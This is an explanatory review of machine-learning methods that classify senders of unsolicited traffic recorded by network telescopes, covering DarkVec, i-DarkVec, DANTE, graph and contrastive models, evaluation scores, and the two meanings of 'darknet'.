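# Machine-learning intrusion detection on unsolicited network traffic: how well it generalises and how it has been evaded

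## What unsolicited traffic is, and the two meanings of "darknet"

A network telescope is a block of internet addresses that its owner announces to the rest of the internet but assigns to no computer. Packets, the small units in which data crosses the internet, still arrive at these addresses, and the owner records them. Because nobody at the receiving end asked for them, network researchers call them unsolicited traffic, or internet background radiation. Since about 2001, researchers have used these recordings to follow worms, botnets and denial-of-service attacks, and more recently to train machine-learning systems, hoping to recognise attackers by their behaviour. It matters whether a system trained on one telescope still works on another network or a year later, and whether attackers can evade it. One term needed to discuss these questions, "darknet", has two meanings that researchers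 regularly mix up.

### What arrives at an address that nobody uses

In ordinary traffic, both ends take part, as when a browser requests a page and a server sends it. Huang, Gioacchini and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Cluster Analysis to Detect and Track Novelty in Network Telescopes*, describe a telescope as a network with neither production services nor clients. Without clients, a telescope sends no requests, so no packet it receives can be a reply to one. Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, accordingly count everything a telescope receives as unsolicited by definition.

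Unsolicited traffic is not necessarily hostile. *Network Telescopes* (Moore, 2003), a set of conference slides for CAIDA, an internet measurement centre in San Diego, lists what a telescope can pick up: scanning, machines infected by worms that spread at random, victims of certain denial-of-service attacks, and misconfiguration. The list still holds, except that botnets now matter more than worms.

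A scan contacts many addresses to find out which ones answer, usually on a particular port. A port is a number that identifies a service, such as 80 for web pages or 23 for Telnet, an old remote-login protocol. Criminals run scans, and so do companies and non-profits that map the internet for defenders. In April 2025, Kempen and colleagues ran a telescope of 336 addresses at five cloud providers and counted about 5.9 million connection attempts from well-known scanners such as Shodan, Censys and Shadowserver.

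Botnet probes are scans too, but they come from machines that malware has taken over and put under a common controller. Mirai, the best-known botnet family, infects poorly protected household devices, partly through Telnet. *Merit Network Telescope* (Ismail, Hammad and colleagues, 2025), which sampled one hour a week of 2024 traffic at a large American telescope, reports that port 23, the Telnet port, received over 20 million packets a month, far more than any other port. Mirai's use of Telnet probably explains much of this traffic.

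A few senders (source addresses, the unit that most telescope classifiers label) account for most of the volume. In *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic*, Ismail, Dyer and colleagues (2026) examined 22 million packets from the same telescope, spread over ten days of January 2025, and found that the busiest 1% of senders had sent 81% of them. The exact share is somewhat uncertain, because the dataset must be a small extract of the traffic from those ten days. In *Characterizing AI-Assisted Bot Traffic in Darknet Data*, Carbajal, Faultersack and colleagues (2026) measured about 43,900 packets a second there in 2025, a rate at which 22 million packets would arrive in little more than eight minutes.

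Backscatter differs from other unsolicited traffic because its senders are victims of an attack. An attacker floods a server with connection requests, each carrying a forged return address chosen at random. The server has no way to detect the forgery, so it replies to those addresses. Some of them belong to the telescope, which therefore receives replies to requests it never sent. *Inferring Internet Denial-of-Service Activity* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2006) used backscatter to make a conservative estimate of denial-of-service activity worldwide, based on 22 recordings made between 2001 and 2004, each at least a week long.

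The rest comes from misconfiguration, such as a device with an outdated address in its settings that keeps trying to reach a server that is no longer there. Cloud telescopes receive more of this traffic because providers reassign addresses, and clients of the previous holder keep contacting them. On Kempen and colleagues' telescope, the daily count fell from about 1,000 packets per address to under 800 during the measurement, which is consistent with this leftover traffic gradually fading.

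*Zooming Into the Darknet* (Kallitsis, Honavar and colleagues, 2021) goes too far in calling any traffic to a network telescope "inherently malicious". A classifier built on that premise would treat the victim of a flooding attack, a research scanner and a forgotten thermostat as attackers.

### How size governs what a telescope records

An address in IPv4, still the common addressing scheme, has 32 bits, so there are about 4.3 billion possible addresses. Engineers write a block of addresses as a slash and a number. All addresses in a /8 share their first 8 bits and all addresses in a /24 share their first 24, so a larger number means a smaller block. *Network Telescopes* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2004), the first systematic account of what telescopes can and cannot measure, considers a sender that picks its targets uniformly at random. Each probe lands in a /x telescope with probability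 p = 1/2^x. The sender needs 1/p probes on average to hit the telescope once, so at r probes a second the average wait is 1/(r × p) seconds.

For a machine that sends 10 probes a second to a /8, that gives 256 / 10 = 25.6 seconds. Smaller blocks fare much worse:

| Telescope | Addresses | Chance per probe | Average wait for the first packet | Wait that is enough in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
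| /8 | 16,777,216 | 1 in 256 | 25.6 seconds | 1.3 minutes |
| /16 | 65,536 | 1 in 65,536 | 1.82 hours | 5.5 hours |
| /24 | 256 | 1 in 16,777,216 | 19.4 days | 58.2 days |

The wait for a first hit varies widely around the average. The chance of at least one hit in n probes is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is about 63% for a /8 and n = 256. In more than a third of cases, therefore, the telescope has recorded nothing after the average number of probes.

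A small telescope can miss a short event entirely. Suppose the victim of an attack sends 500 replies a second to random addresses for one minute, 30,000 in all. A /8 would receive about 117 of them, with a 95.2% chance of receiving at least 100. A /16 would have only a 36.7% chance of receiving any. Kempen and colleagues found the same effect in real traffic. During the same weeks of 2025, a /16 telescope in the Netherlands recorded attacks on roughly 19,500 targets, while the 336 cloud addresses recorded attacks on 109.

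Even small telescopes receive a lot of traffic. The /24 that Huang and colleagues used, on a university campus in Turin, received packets from about 45,000 senders a day in 2021. A machine that probes at random 10 times a second for a day has about a 5% chance of reaching a given /24, so those 45,000 must be a sample of a much larger population.

A telescope's size also affects whether detection rules work. Zeek, an open-source network monitor, by default counts a source as a scanner once it has tried 25 different addresses on one port within five minutes. Kempen and colleagues calculated that in fifteen minutes, a scanner sending 100,000 packets a second would deliver about 226,430 packets to the large telescope at the University of California San Diego. It would deliver only about 7 to their own 336-address telescope, too few to reach Zeek's threshold.

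These calculations all assume random targets, and that assumption is becoming less accurate. Kempen and colleagues cite evidence that scanners increasingly prefer particular networks and can avoid well-known telescopes. Of the roughly 941,000 scanners they identified across three telescopes, only 0.6% appeared on all three. The telescopes' different sizes explain part of this low overlap, but location matters too, because the scanners that visited only the cloud addresses concentrated on different services from the rest. The big telescopes are also shrinking as unused addresses become valuable. The San Diego telescope now has 63.56% of its original /8, and the Merit telescope in Michigan, which also started with a /8, has had around 500,000 addresses since 2018.

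### Detecting intrusions, and scoring the detector

An intrusion detection system is software that watches network traffic and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. It can work from signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. If 40 of 1,000 senders carry the fingerprint of a known botnet and another 25 belong to a botnet nobody has described yet, a signature rule detects only the 40.

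Anomaly detection instead learns a baseline of normal traffic and reports departures from it. Suppose a network usually carries 1,000 packets a second, with a standard deviation of 100, and the alarm goes off three standard deviations above the mean, at 1,300. A new worm that pushes the rate to 1,500 triggers the alarm, although no signature for it exists. A harmless backup that pushes the rate to 1,400 also triggers it. Carbajal and colleagues note that systems in industrial networks typically combine both approaches, and that many baselines rely on the unstated assumption that background traffic is fairly random and stable over time.

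Kallitsis and colleagues point out that attacks are hard to find on a working network because they are often small and mixed in with normal use. A telescope receives no normal traffic, so a model trained there learns to tell one kind of unsolicited sender from another, such as Mirai from a research scanner, but does not learn to tell an attack from an employee reading the news.

Such models learn with or without labels. In supervised learning, the researcher supplies examples with their correct labels, called the ground truth. For example, the data might include three known Mirai machines that contacted 1, 2 and 2 ports, and three research scanners that contacted 400, 900 and 1,500. A simple classifier gives a new sender the label of its nearest neighbours, so it would label a sender that contacted 3 ports "Mirai". An unsupervised method gets the same six numbers without labels. It can still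 separate the three small numbers from the three large ones, but a researcher has to work out what each group is.

Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) write in *Cross-network Embeddings Transfer for Traffic Analysis* that a lack of labelled data is often the major bottleneck in applying machine learning to traffic. Huang and colleagues therefore clustered about 8,000 active senders a day into 53 to 69 groups without using labels, then named groups after the most common label among their members. They had known labels for only 13 classes of sender.

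Papers on this subject often report three scores. As an example, suppose 50 of 1,000 senders belong to a botnet, and a classifier flags 60 senders, 40 of which do belong to it.

- Precision is the share of flagged senders that really belong to the botnet: 40/60, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of the botnet that the classifier found: 40/50, or 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73. A low value in either pulls it down sharply.

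Plain accuracy would look much better. The classifier got 970 of 1,000 senders right, or 97%, but a program that flagged nobody would score 95%. With several classes, researchers often report the macro-averaged F1, which gives each class the same weight regardless of size. F1 scores of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.40 on three classes average to 0.78, so the poor result on the third class lowers the average noticeably even if that class has only a dozen members.

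### Two things called "darknet"

In the 1970s "darknet" meant machines isolated from ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, that could receive messages but did not answer. Many measurement researchers use the word in a similar sense, to mean unused address space, which others call a "network telescope".

In the other sense, which is better known to the public, a darknet is a network that people can reach only with special software. The standard example is Tor, which passes a user's traffic through a chain of relays and wraps it in layers of encryption, so that each relay knows only its immediate neighbours in the chain. News coverage of Silk Road, a drug market that ran on Tor, did much to spread this usage. Machine-learning papers have extended the term to virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted tunnels and don't host hidden markets. "Tor/VPN traffic" is a less ambiguous name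 for traffic in this second sense.

The two kinds of data have little in common. A telescope records incoming packets that get no reply, and the label of interest is who sent them. Tor/VPN datasets consist of real two-way connections, which researchers summarise as flows, with one row of statistics per connection, and the labels identify the tool or application that produced each flow. CIC-Darknet2020, a widely used dataset, sorts its flows into Tor, non-Tor, VPN and non-VPN, and then by activity, such as browsing, chat or video. It has no class for attackers, so a high score on it shows that a model can spot Tor, but not whether it can recognise a botnet in telescope data.

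Gioacchini and colleagues warn in a footnote on their first page that darknets, or network telescopes, "shall not be confused with the Darkweb". Carbajal and colleagues, who work with telescope recordings, were less careful. They state that sophisticated bots pace their traffic to blend into the background, and one of the two works they cite for this is a 2023 attack by Rust-Nguyen, Sharma and Stamp on a classifier of Tor and VPN traffic. They also cite that paper as a study that used large telescopes and as research that tracked changes in scanning. It did neither. Its title, *Darknet Traffic Classification and Adversarial Attacks Using Machine Learning*, may have caused the mistake. The claim about bots may still be true, but this paper does not support it.

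*Darknet Traffic Analysis*, a review by Saleem, Islam and Islam (2023), mixes the two meanings. Its introduction defines the darknet as unused address space, also called "network telescopes", but then says it is "dark" because it is anonymous and hosts a marketplace that runs on cryptocurrency, which cannot be true of empty addresses. A later section headed "Darknet" covers the anonymity and peer-to-peer systems Tor, I2P, Freenet, ZeroNet and JonDonym. The literature search combined "Darknet", "Tor" or "Darkweb" with terms such as "traffic analysis", so the 66 papers reviewed include both kinds, and a recording from a /24 telescope on a university campus is listed among the datasets alongside CIC-Darknet2020. Anyone using an accuracy figure from the review has to check the original paper to see which kind of traffic was classified.

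Recent papers still use "darknet" in both senses. *Characterizing AI-Assisted Bot Traffic in Darknet Data* (May 2026) uses it to mean a network telescope. *Behavioral Information Leakage in Darknet Traffic* (August 2026) uses it to mean Tor, I2P, Freenet and ZeroNet, and the classes to predict are combinations such as browsing over Tor or video over Freenet.

### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means altering traffic so that an already trained classifier mislabels it. The model itself stays as it was, and only the input changes.

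Poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong patterns. Telescopes seem vulnerable to it in principle, because anyone on the internet can add to their data by sending them packets.

Telescope researchers also use "evasion" more loosely. When Kempen and colleagues write that well-known telescopes are open to evasion, they mean that a scanner can skip those addresses. "Avoidance" is a better word for this, because the packets never reach a classifier that could get them wrong.

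## How classifiers of telescope traffic are built

A telescope records a long list of packets. For most of them, the useful details are the time, source address, destination address, port and protocol. To label senders as, for example, "Mirai" or "Censys", researchers describe each sender with a row of numbers and then compare the rows. The systems differ mainly in where the numbers come from. Some researchers choose them by hand, while others train a neural network to produce them, in which case the row is called an embedding.

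### Port shares and a nearest-neighbour vote

An obvious first set of features is the share of a sender's packets that goes to each port. *DarkVec* (Gioacchini, Vassio and colleagues, 2021) used these shares as a baseline for its own system. The data came from a /24 telescope on a university campus, which received 63.6 million packets from 543,900 senders in 30 days of March 2021. The study dropped every sender with fewer than ten packets, which left about a fifth of the senders but most of the traffic.

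The ground truth came from a fingerprint that Mirai leaves in packet headers and from the addresses that scanning projects such as Censys and Shodan publish. Of the 22,399 remaining senders active on the last day, 8,127 could be assigned to nine classes. The other 14,272 went into a tenth class, "Unknown", which may well include unrecognised members of the other nine.

The researchers merged the five busiest ports of each class into a list of 28, then calculated the percentage of each sender's packets that went to each port. They deliberately chose ports in a way that favours the nine known classes, to give the baseline a good chance.

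A nearest-neighbour classifier then finds the seven labelled senders whose rows are most similar to a new sender's and returns the most common label among them. It measures similarity by the cosine, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the two rows' vector lengths. The cosine is 1 when two senders split their packets in the same proportions and 0 when they have no port in common. For example, a new sender with 80% of its packets on port 23 and 20% on port 80 has a similarity of 0.99 to a known Mirai machine with a 90/10 split. Its similarity to a research scanner with 10% on port 23, 50% on port 80 and 40% on port 443 is 0.34.

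This baseline recognised Mirai almost perfectly but found only 42% of Censys's senders, partly because different groups use the same ports. Ten senders from the University of Michigan's engineering college contacted only port 53, which serves the internet's name system, and many other senders contacted it too. Port shares also leave out timing. Ten machines that all probe port 53 in the same minute get the same rows as ten unrelated machines that probe it at random times during the day.

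### DarkVec: senders as words

DarkVec uses the timing. It applies Word2Vec, a method that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, which learns a vector for each word from the words near it. "Monday" and "Tuesday" occur in similar sentences, so they get similar vectors. DarkVec treats each sender's address as a word and the sequence of senders that reach one service as a sentence. Machines under a common controller tend to work at the same time, so their addresses should often appear near each other.

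A toy example shows the steps. Five senders, A to E, send eleven packets within an hour to port 22 (remote login) and port 445 (Windows file sharing). The packets arrive in the order A, D, B, E, C, A, D, B, E, C, C. DarkVec first splits them by service:

- Port 22: A, B, C, A, B, C
- Port 445: D, E, D, E, C

Sender C appears in both sentences, since it contacted both ports.

Next comes the context window. In a sequence [w₁, …, wₙ] with window size c, the context of wᵢ is the c senders before it and the c senders after it:

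[wᵢ₋c, …, wᵢ₋₁, wᵢ₊₁, …, wᵢ₊c]

With c = 3, the context of the first A on port 22 is B, C, A. The second A has A, B, C before it and only B, C after it, because the sentence ends there. (DarkVec fills such gaps with an empty word.) The table counts how often each sender occurs in the contexts of each of the others, and of itself, over both ports:

| Contexts of | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
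| A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Word2Vec does not build this table. Its skip-gram model, a small neural network, gets one sender at a time and has to predict which senders are in its context. Each sender i has a vector vᵢ, and a second vector uᵢ for its role as somebody's neighbour. The predicted probability that sender o appears near sender i is

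P(o | i) = exp(uₒ · vᵢ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all senders. The vectors start out random, so at first the network gives each of the five senders a probability of about 20%. Training then adjusts the vectors towards the real frequencies. For A, these are 25% for A itself, 37.5% each for B and C, and nothing for D and E.

With 100,000 senders, the sum in the formula takes a lot of computation, so the usual shortcut is negative sampling, which contrasts each true neighbour with a few senders that never occur in the context. DarkVec's vectors have only 50 entries, far too few to store a separate figure for each of 100,000 possible neighbours, so senders with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors.

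In the toy example, the cosine similarity between rows of the table can stand in for the similarity between learned vectors. The similarity between A and B is 0.95. C's similarity is 0.86 to both A and B, 0.50 to D and 0.47 to E, so its three nearest neighbours are A, B and D. If A and B are known Mirai machines, D and E belong to a research scanner, and C is unlabelled, the vote is two to one for Mirai.

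Splitting the packets by service matters a lot here. In a single sentence with all eleven packets, A and D would be next to each other twice although they are unrelated. Gioacchini and colleagues compared three ways of defining a service: all ports together, one service for each of the most popular ports plus one for the rest, and 15 services defined by hand, such as mail or databases. Treating all ports as one service worked clearly worst.

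The method depends on senders being coordinated. It recognised the ten Michigan senders without error because they all sent their packets in short bursts at the same moments. It did badly on Stretchoid, a scanning project whose machines each send a few packets at irregular intervals. Those senders appear in more or less random contexts, so their vectors are probably also close to random.

### From vectors to labels and clusters

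A vote among neighbours always gives a sender a label, even if it resembles none of the known groups. When Gioacchini and colleagues used DarkVec to label unknown senders, they therefore sorted the candidates by average distance to their neighbours and checked them by hand, closest first. They stopped once the distance exceeded any they had measured within the known class. Through these checks, they found new senders that behaved very much like Shodan's servers.

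The alternative is to cluster the vectors, which needs no labels. *i-DarkVec* (Gioacchini, Vassio and colleagues, 2023) links each sender to its three nearest neighbours and runs the Louvain algorithm on the resulting graph. Louvain finds groups with many more links inside them than random linking would produce, and it sets the number of groups automatically. It found 70 groups, while two standard alternatives, k-means and hierarchical clustering, found 12 and 3. The researchers judged these too coarse, partly because their ground truth already contained at least ten groups, so labels had some influence on the choice of an unsupervised method.

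Some of the 70 clusters separated senders more finely than the labels did. The system divided 144 Censys machines into seven clusters that were active at different times and scanned different ports, apparently because Censys divides its scanning that way. It also grouped 345 senders into 13 clusters that turned out to belong to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit scanner that the researchers had not thought to include in their ground truth.

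Clustering doesn't label the groups it finds, so the researchers looked up who owned the addresses, consulted public blocklists and checked the senders' web pages for an explanation. The resulting labels are partly guesswork. The published list includes one group of 29 senders twice, first as a suspicious scanner of Docker and then as an "exploiter" of Kubernetes. Docker and Kubernetes are both tools for running software in containers, and they are easy to mix up from port numbers alone.

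### Updating the model every day

DarkVec learns from one fixed recording, so a sender that first appears the next day has no vector until DarkVec retrains from scratch on the whole recording plus the new day. Telescopes receive packets from new addresses every hour, much faster than a language gains new words. The campus telescope recorded about 40,000 senders on the first day and more than 500,000 within 30 days.

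i-DarkVec starts from random weights on the first day only. On each later day it builds sentences from that day's packets alone, and it continues training from the weights of the day before, with a single pass over the new data. New senders get vectors, and the vectors of returning senders shift to reflect the latest traffic. Older days still have an influence through the weights, but it fades.

Training i-DarkVec on the 30-day recording took about 2 minutes, against 1.2 hours for DarkVec. Daily updating explains only part of the difference, because the i-DarkVec run also used a context window of 5 instead of 25 and made one pass over the data instead of 20. In the researchers' earlier tests, DarkVec needed only about 20 minutes with a window of 5. Daily updating is still the bigger advantage for a telescope that runs all year, because each update takes roughly the same time, while full retraining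 takes longer as data accumulates.

i-DarkVec still leaves out quiet senders, because a sender needs ten packets before it gets a vector. One day of data covered only about 35% of the senders that 30 days covered. Gioacchini and colleagues also warn that a model of this kind is "hard to generalise", because it records which addresses were active together in a particular period.

### Other ways to describe a sender

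DANTE, which is older than DarkVec, treats ports as words. Cohen, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) developed it with Deutsche Telekom, which recorded traffic to 1,126 unused addresses. A sentence is the sequence of ports that one sender contacts on one telescope address, such as 23, 23, 2323. Word2Vec learns a vector for each port, and the sender's vector is the average of the port vectors in its sequence. If port 23 had the vector (0.9, 0.1) and port 2323 had (0.8, 0.2), this sender would get (0.87, 0.13). The learned vectors for these two ports are also close together, because both ports carry Telnet and occur in the same sequences.

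Averaging discards the order of the ports. In one cluster, some senders tried port 9527 before port 5555 and others did the reverse, but DANTE gives both the same vector if the counts match. Because there are only about 65,000 ports, a trained port model can describe a sender that was absent from its training data, and Cohen and colleagues expected to reuse one for a long time. DANTE needs no labels for training. The DBSCAN clustering algorithm groups the senders in each four-hour window, and analysts name the clusters that match nothing seen before. The team chose settings that produced about four new clusters a day, which the company's security experts considered a reasonable workload, so the number of "new threats" it reported depends partly on staffing.

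When Gioacchini and colleagues tried to run DANTE on five days of their own data, training had not finished after ten days. The slow step was training the port model, which Cohen and colleagues did not intend to repeat often. With a trained port model, Deutsche Telekom's 50-core cluster processed a four-hour window in about a minute.

*Zooming Into the Darknet*, from 2021, goes back to hand-made features but uses many more of them. It describes each sender's day by 12 kinds of feature, including the number of packets and bytes, how long the scanning lasted, the set of ports and how many telescope addresses it reached. Two of the 12, the ports open on the sender's own machine and tags such as its device type, come from Censys, which scans the whole internet. The paper encodes a set of ports as a long row of zeros and ones, with one position for each common port.

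An autoencoder then shortens these rows. It consists of an encoder f, which compresses a row x to 50 numbers, and a decoder g, which tries to rebuild the row from them. Training minimises the total reconstruction error

Σ ‖g(f(x)) − x‖²

plus a penalty on large weights. If the decoder can rebuild the row from 50 numbers, those numbers must hold most of the information, and no labels are necessary. The researchers grouped the compressed rows into 200 clusters with k-means, which assigns each row to the nearest of 200 centres. To explain the clusters, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about features, to predict which cluster a sender belongs to. Such a tree is easy to read but leaves out a lot. One for a day in September 2020 covered only the four largest clusters, which held about a tenth of the day's 467,293 entries.

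A graph is another natural way to represent this traffic. Gioacchini, Cavallo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Temporal GNN Embeddings for Darknet Traffic Analysis*, drew one graph a day, with senders on one side, ports on the other, and a link for every sender that contacted a port. The number of packets is the link's weight. Each sender and port also carries 37 numbers, such as statistics on packet sizes. A graph neural network computes a new vector for each node u from its own vector and those of its neighbours:

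zᵤ = Σᵥ ŵᵤᵥ W zᵥ

Here ŵᵤᵥ is the weight of the link, scaled so that a node's weights add up to 1, and W is a matrix that the network learns. A sender that sent most of its packets to port 23 therefore gets most of its new vector from port 23. After two rounds, the vectors also reflect the behaviour of the neighbours' neighbours. A memory component adds information from the graphs of the previous five days.

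Training needs no labels because the task is to tell real links from invented ones. Labels are used only afterwards, in a vote among the three nearest neighbours. The vectors were poor without the 37 numbers. With those numbers and daily updates, the system scored about as well as i-DarkVec. Network engineers also find a graph of senders and ports easier to understand than a comparison with sentences.

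Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Generic Multi-Modal Representation Learning for Network Traffic Analysis* (2024). They fed Word2Vec vectors and plain traffic statistics into one autoencoder and trained a supervised classifier on the result. On telescope data, the port and packet-length statistics alone did as well as the full combination. This weakens the argument for embeddings that rested on the failure of the port shares in 2021. Hand-made features can evidently work well if they are the right ones and are used with a stronger classifier.

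### Alarms for ports instead of labels for senders

Anomaly detection on telescope data tracks aggregate counts rather than individual senders. Kartsioukas, Tandon and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Sparse Anomalies in High-Dimensional Network Telescope Signals*, counted how many different senders contacted each port in each minute and looked for sudden jumps in any port's count.

A fixed limit would not work well, since scanning follows daily and weekly cycles. The researchers model the traffic at time t as

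xₜ = B fₜ + uₜ + εₜ

where fₜ holds a few rhythms that many ports share, B states how strongly each port follows each rhythm, uₜ is the anomaly and εₜ is noise. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the main patterns that many curves have in common, estimates the shared part and keeps updating it as new data arrive. The algorithm subtracts this part and raises an alarm on any port where the remainder is more than L standard deviations from its average.

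Suppose the shared rhythms predict 50 senders on a port at noon and 95 in the evening, with a standard deviation of 8, and the alarm threshold L is 7 standard deviations. If 120 senders appear at noon, the remainder is 70, or 8.75 standard deviations, and the alarm goes off. If 100 appear in the evening, the remainder is only 5, so it does not.

The method flags anomalies, meaning departures from the usual unsolicited traffic. In data from September 2016 covering the 50 busiest ports, it flagged port 2323 around 6 September, when Mirai began to scan it. It needs no labels, only a few days of traffic to start from. It returns a port and a time, so an analyst still has to find out which senders are responsible.

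### Contrastive learning and correlation clustering

The newest method in this line needs neither hand-designed features nor a fixed vocabulary of addresses. In *Contrastive Learning and Correlation Clustering for Sequences of Network Telescope Data*, Presberger, Männel and colleagues (2026) used one hour of traffic that the San Diego telescope recorded in July 2024. They sorted each source's records by time and cut them into sequences of 128. Each record contains a destination address, a port, a protocol and the time since the previous record. The source address is used only for sorting, not as an input.

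A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, turns each sequence into a vector of 128 numbers. The training signal comes from a simple assumption, that two sequences from the same source should resemble each other more than sequences from different sources. For a pair i and j from one source, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sᵢ · sⱼ / τ) / Σ exp(sᵢ · sₗ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over every other sequence l in the batch, and sᵢ · sⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The loss is small when j is much more similar to i than the rest are. The researchers set τ to 0.07, so each extra 0.07 of similarity multiplies a term by about 2.7. The few sequences from other sources that look most like i therefore dominate the sum, and training concentrates on separating those.

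The researchers then group the sequences by correlation clustering. They subtract an offset δ from each similarity, so that similar pairs get a positive score and dissimilar pairs a negative one. The algorithm looks for the grouping with the lowest total score over pairs placed in different clusters. For example, suppose the offset is 0.26 and sequences 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.8, 2 and 3 have 0.5, and 1 and 3 have 0.1. The scores are then 0.54, 0.24 and −0.16. Keeping all three together separates no pairs, so the total is 0. Splitting off sequence 3 gives 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08, which is higher, so the algorithm keeps sequence 3 in the cluster although it is unlike sequence 1. If the similarity of 1 and 3 fell to −0.1, splitting off sequence 3 would give −0.12, and the algorithm would separate it. The data and the offset determine the number of clusters.

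The network trains without labels, but the clustering uses some to set δ. The researchers tried 101 values and kept 0.26 because its clusters agreed best with known scanner labels on the training data.

The method also needs a big telescope. At the San Diego telescope, which has about 10.5 million addresses, a scanner that picks targets at random has to send about 15 packets a second to fill one sequence of 128 within the hour, assuming one record per packet. At a /24 telescope, the scanner would have to send about 600,000 packets a second. DarkVec requires only ten packets in a month.

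The systems also differ in whether they can describe a sender that was absent from the training data:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Labels | New sender? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port shares with a vote | Percentage of packets per port | A known group | Yes, for the vote | Yes |
| DarkVec, i-DarkVec | Order in which senders reach each service | A vector, then a group or cluster | Only for the vote | Not until the next training or update |
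| DANTE | Ports each sender contacts, in order | A cluster of senders | Analysts name new clusters | Yes |
| Autoencoder with k-means | 12 kinds of daily feature | One of 200 clusters | No | Yes |
| Graph neural network | Daily graph of senders and ports, with 37 numbers per node | A vector, then a group | Only for the vote | Yes |
| Anomaly detection | Senders per port per minute | An alarm for a port and time | No | Does not apply |
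| Contrastive learning with correlation clustering | Sequences of 128 records | A vector, then a cluster of sequences | Only to set the offset | Yes |

### What a label on a sender means

Apart from the anomaly detector, which reports on ports, these systems identify which group a sender resembles. An intrusion detection system on a working network must instead decide whether a particular flow is part of an attack. Presberger and colleagues make this distinction when they say that they study the structure of scanning activity, in contrast to FlowTransformer, a 2024 system that learns from labelled flows to classify traffic as benign or malicious.

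One difference is that the label goes to an address, which can stand for several machines. An infected camera and a laptop behind the same home router share one public address, and the label "Mirai" is correct only for the camera. This causes no trouble at a telescope, which receives only the camera's packets. But an online shop that blocks the address also turns away the laptop's owner, whose flows are harmless.

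The possible labels also differ, because a telescope supplies no examples of normal use. On an office network, the port-share classifier would have to give every employee's computer one of its ten labels, even if the computer was being used normally.

The third difference is how much of an attack the data contain. Cohen and colleagues point out that a telescope records only the start of a communication. Most services begin with a short exchange in which the server has to reply. Nothing at the telescope replies, so the password guesses or malicious commands that would have followed never arrive. Two senders can therefore probe port 22 in the same way but do quite different things once a server replies.

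In the graph study, Gioacchini and colleagues had labels for some senders from a honeypot, a decoy machine that replies to visitors and records what they do. These labels identified senders that guessed passwords, sent spam or exploited vulnerabilities. Using telescope data, the best model recognised these three classes poorly, with F1 scores of 0.63, 0.47 and 0.10, while it scored above 0.9 on most of the known scanning projects. There were few exploiters, which may account for part of their very low score. But there were plenty of spammers, and the model did far better on several scanning projects with fewer senders. The researchers give a likelier explanation, that a telescope interacts too little with its visitors to reveal what they are after.

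## Tests on traffic from a single telescope

Most accuracy figures for telescope classifiers come from the same telescope that supplied the training data. Researchers label some of its senders and report the percentage of those labels that the system recovers. This is a fair test of whether the model places members of a known group close together. It is much weaker evidence about senders that nobody could label, and it does not measure how often the system would raise a false alarm on an ordinary network.

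### The i-DarkVec experiment

The best-documented test is of i-DarkVec, which learns a vector for each sender from the order in which senders arrive. Gioacchini and colleagues scored it on their March 2021 recording from the Turin campus, using the 8,127 labelled senders among the 22,399 active on the last day.

The scoring method, called leave-one-out, hides one sender's label at a time, predicts it by a vote among the five senders with the most similar vectors, and compares the prediction with the true label. For one of the ten machines from Michigan's engineering college, the other nine keep their labels, so the prediction is correct if most of its five nearest neighbours are among those nine.

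This test is fairly easy because it hides only the sender's label. The model learned the sender's vector from data that included its packets, and all the other members of the sender's group are still labelled. An analyst who had identified 7,350 members of a botnet and wanted to classify one more sender would face the same task.

After training on 30 days of traffic, i-DarkVec gave 97% of the labelled senders the right label, and the original DarkVec 96%. With five days of traffic, i-DarkVec again reached 97%, DarkVec fell to 93%, and IP2VEC, an older system that learns vectors for addresses, ports and protocols from flow records, reached 67%. The five-day figures leave out the 18% of labelled senders that had sent too few packets to get a vector. IP2VEC had not finished preparing the 30-day data after ten hours.

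Gioacchini and colleagues tuned i-DarkVec on the same last day they used to score it. They tried different numbers of ports, neighbours and context senders, and kept the values that worked best on that day's senders. This probably inflated the result only a little, because the last tuning step raised the macro-averaged F1 from 0.87 to about 0.90 and several similar settings did almost as well.

### Averages over senders and over classes

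The i-DarkVec paper's accuracy of 0.97 is an average over senders, although the paper at one point calls it a "macro accuracy", which would normally mean an average over classes. The paper defines accuracy as the probability that an address gets the correct class. The per-class results confirm this, since the nine recall figures average 0.97 when weighted by class size and 0.87 when unweighted.

Of the 8,127 labelled senders, 7,351 are "Mirai-like". A program that gave every sender that label would be right 90% of the time, but its macro-averaged F1 would be only 0.11.

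The table shows the share of each class that i-DarkVec found, next to the port-share baseline from the same study. The last three rows are calculated from the rows above them.

| Class | Senders | Found by port shares | Found by i-DarkVec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai-like | 7,351 | 100% | 98% |
| Censys | 336 | 42% | 100% |
| Stretchoid | 104 | 3% | 31% |
| Internet Census | 103 | 67% | 99% |
| BinaryEdge | 101 | 67% | 100% |
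| Sharashka | 50 | 32% | 100% |
| Ipip | 49 | 0% | 57% |
| Shodan | 23 | 13% | 100% |
| Michigan engineering college | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| All labelled senders | 8,127 | 94% | 97% |
| All except Mirai-like | 776 | 40% | 88% |
| Plain average of the nine classes | | 47% | 87% |

Across all labelled senders, i-DarkVec is only three points better than a port-share baseline that its developers called unsatisfactory. The improvement comes from the 776 senders that belong to scanning projects, of which i-DarkVec finds 88% and the baseline 40%. On Mirai, i-DarkVec is slightly worse and misses roughly 150 machines that the baseline catches.

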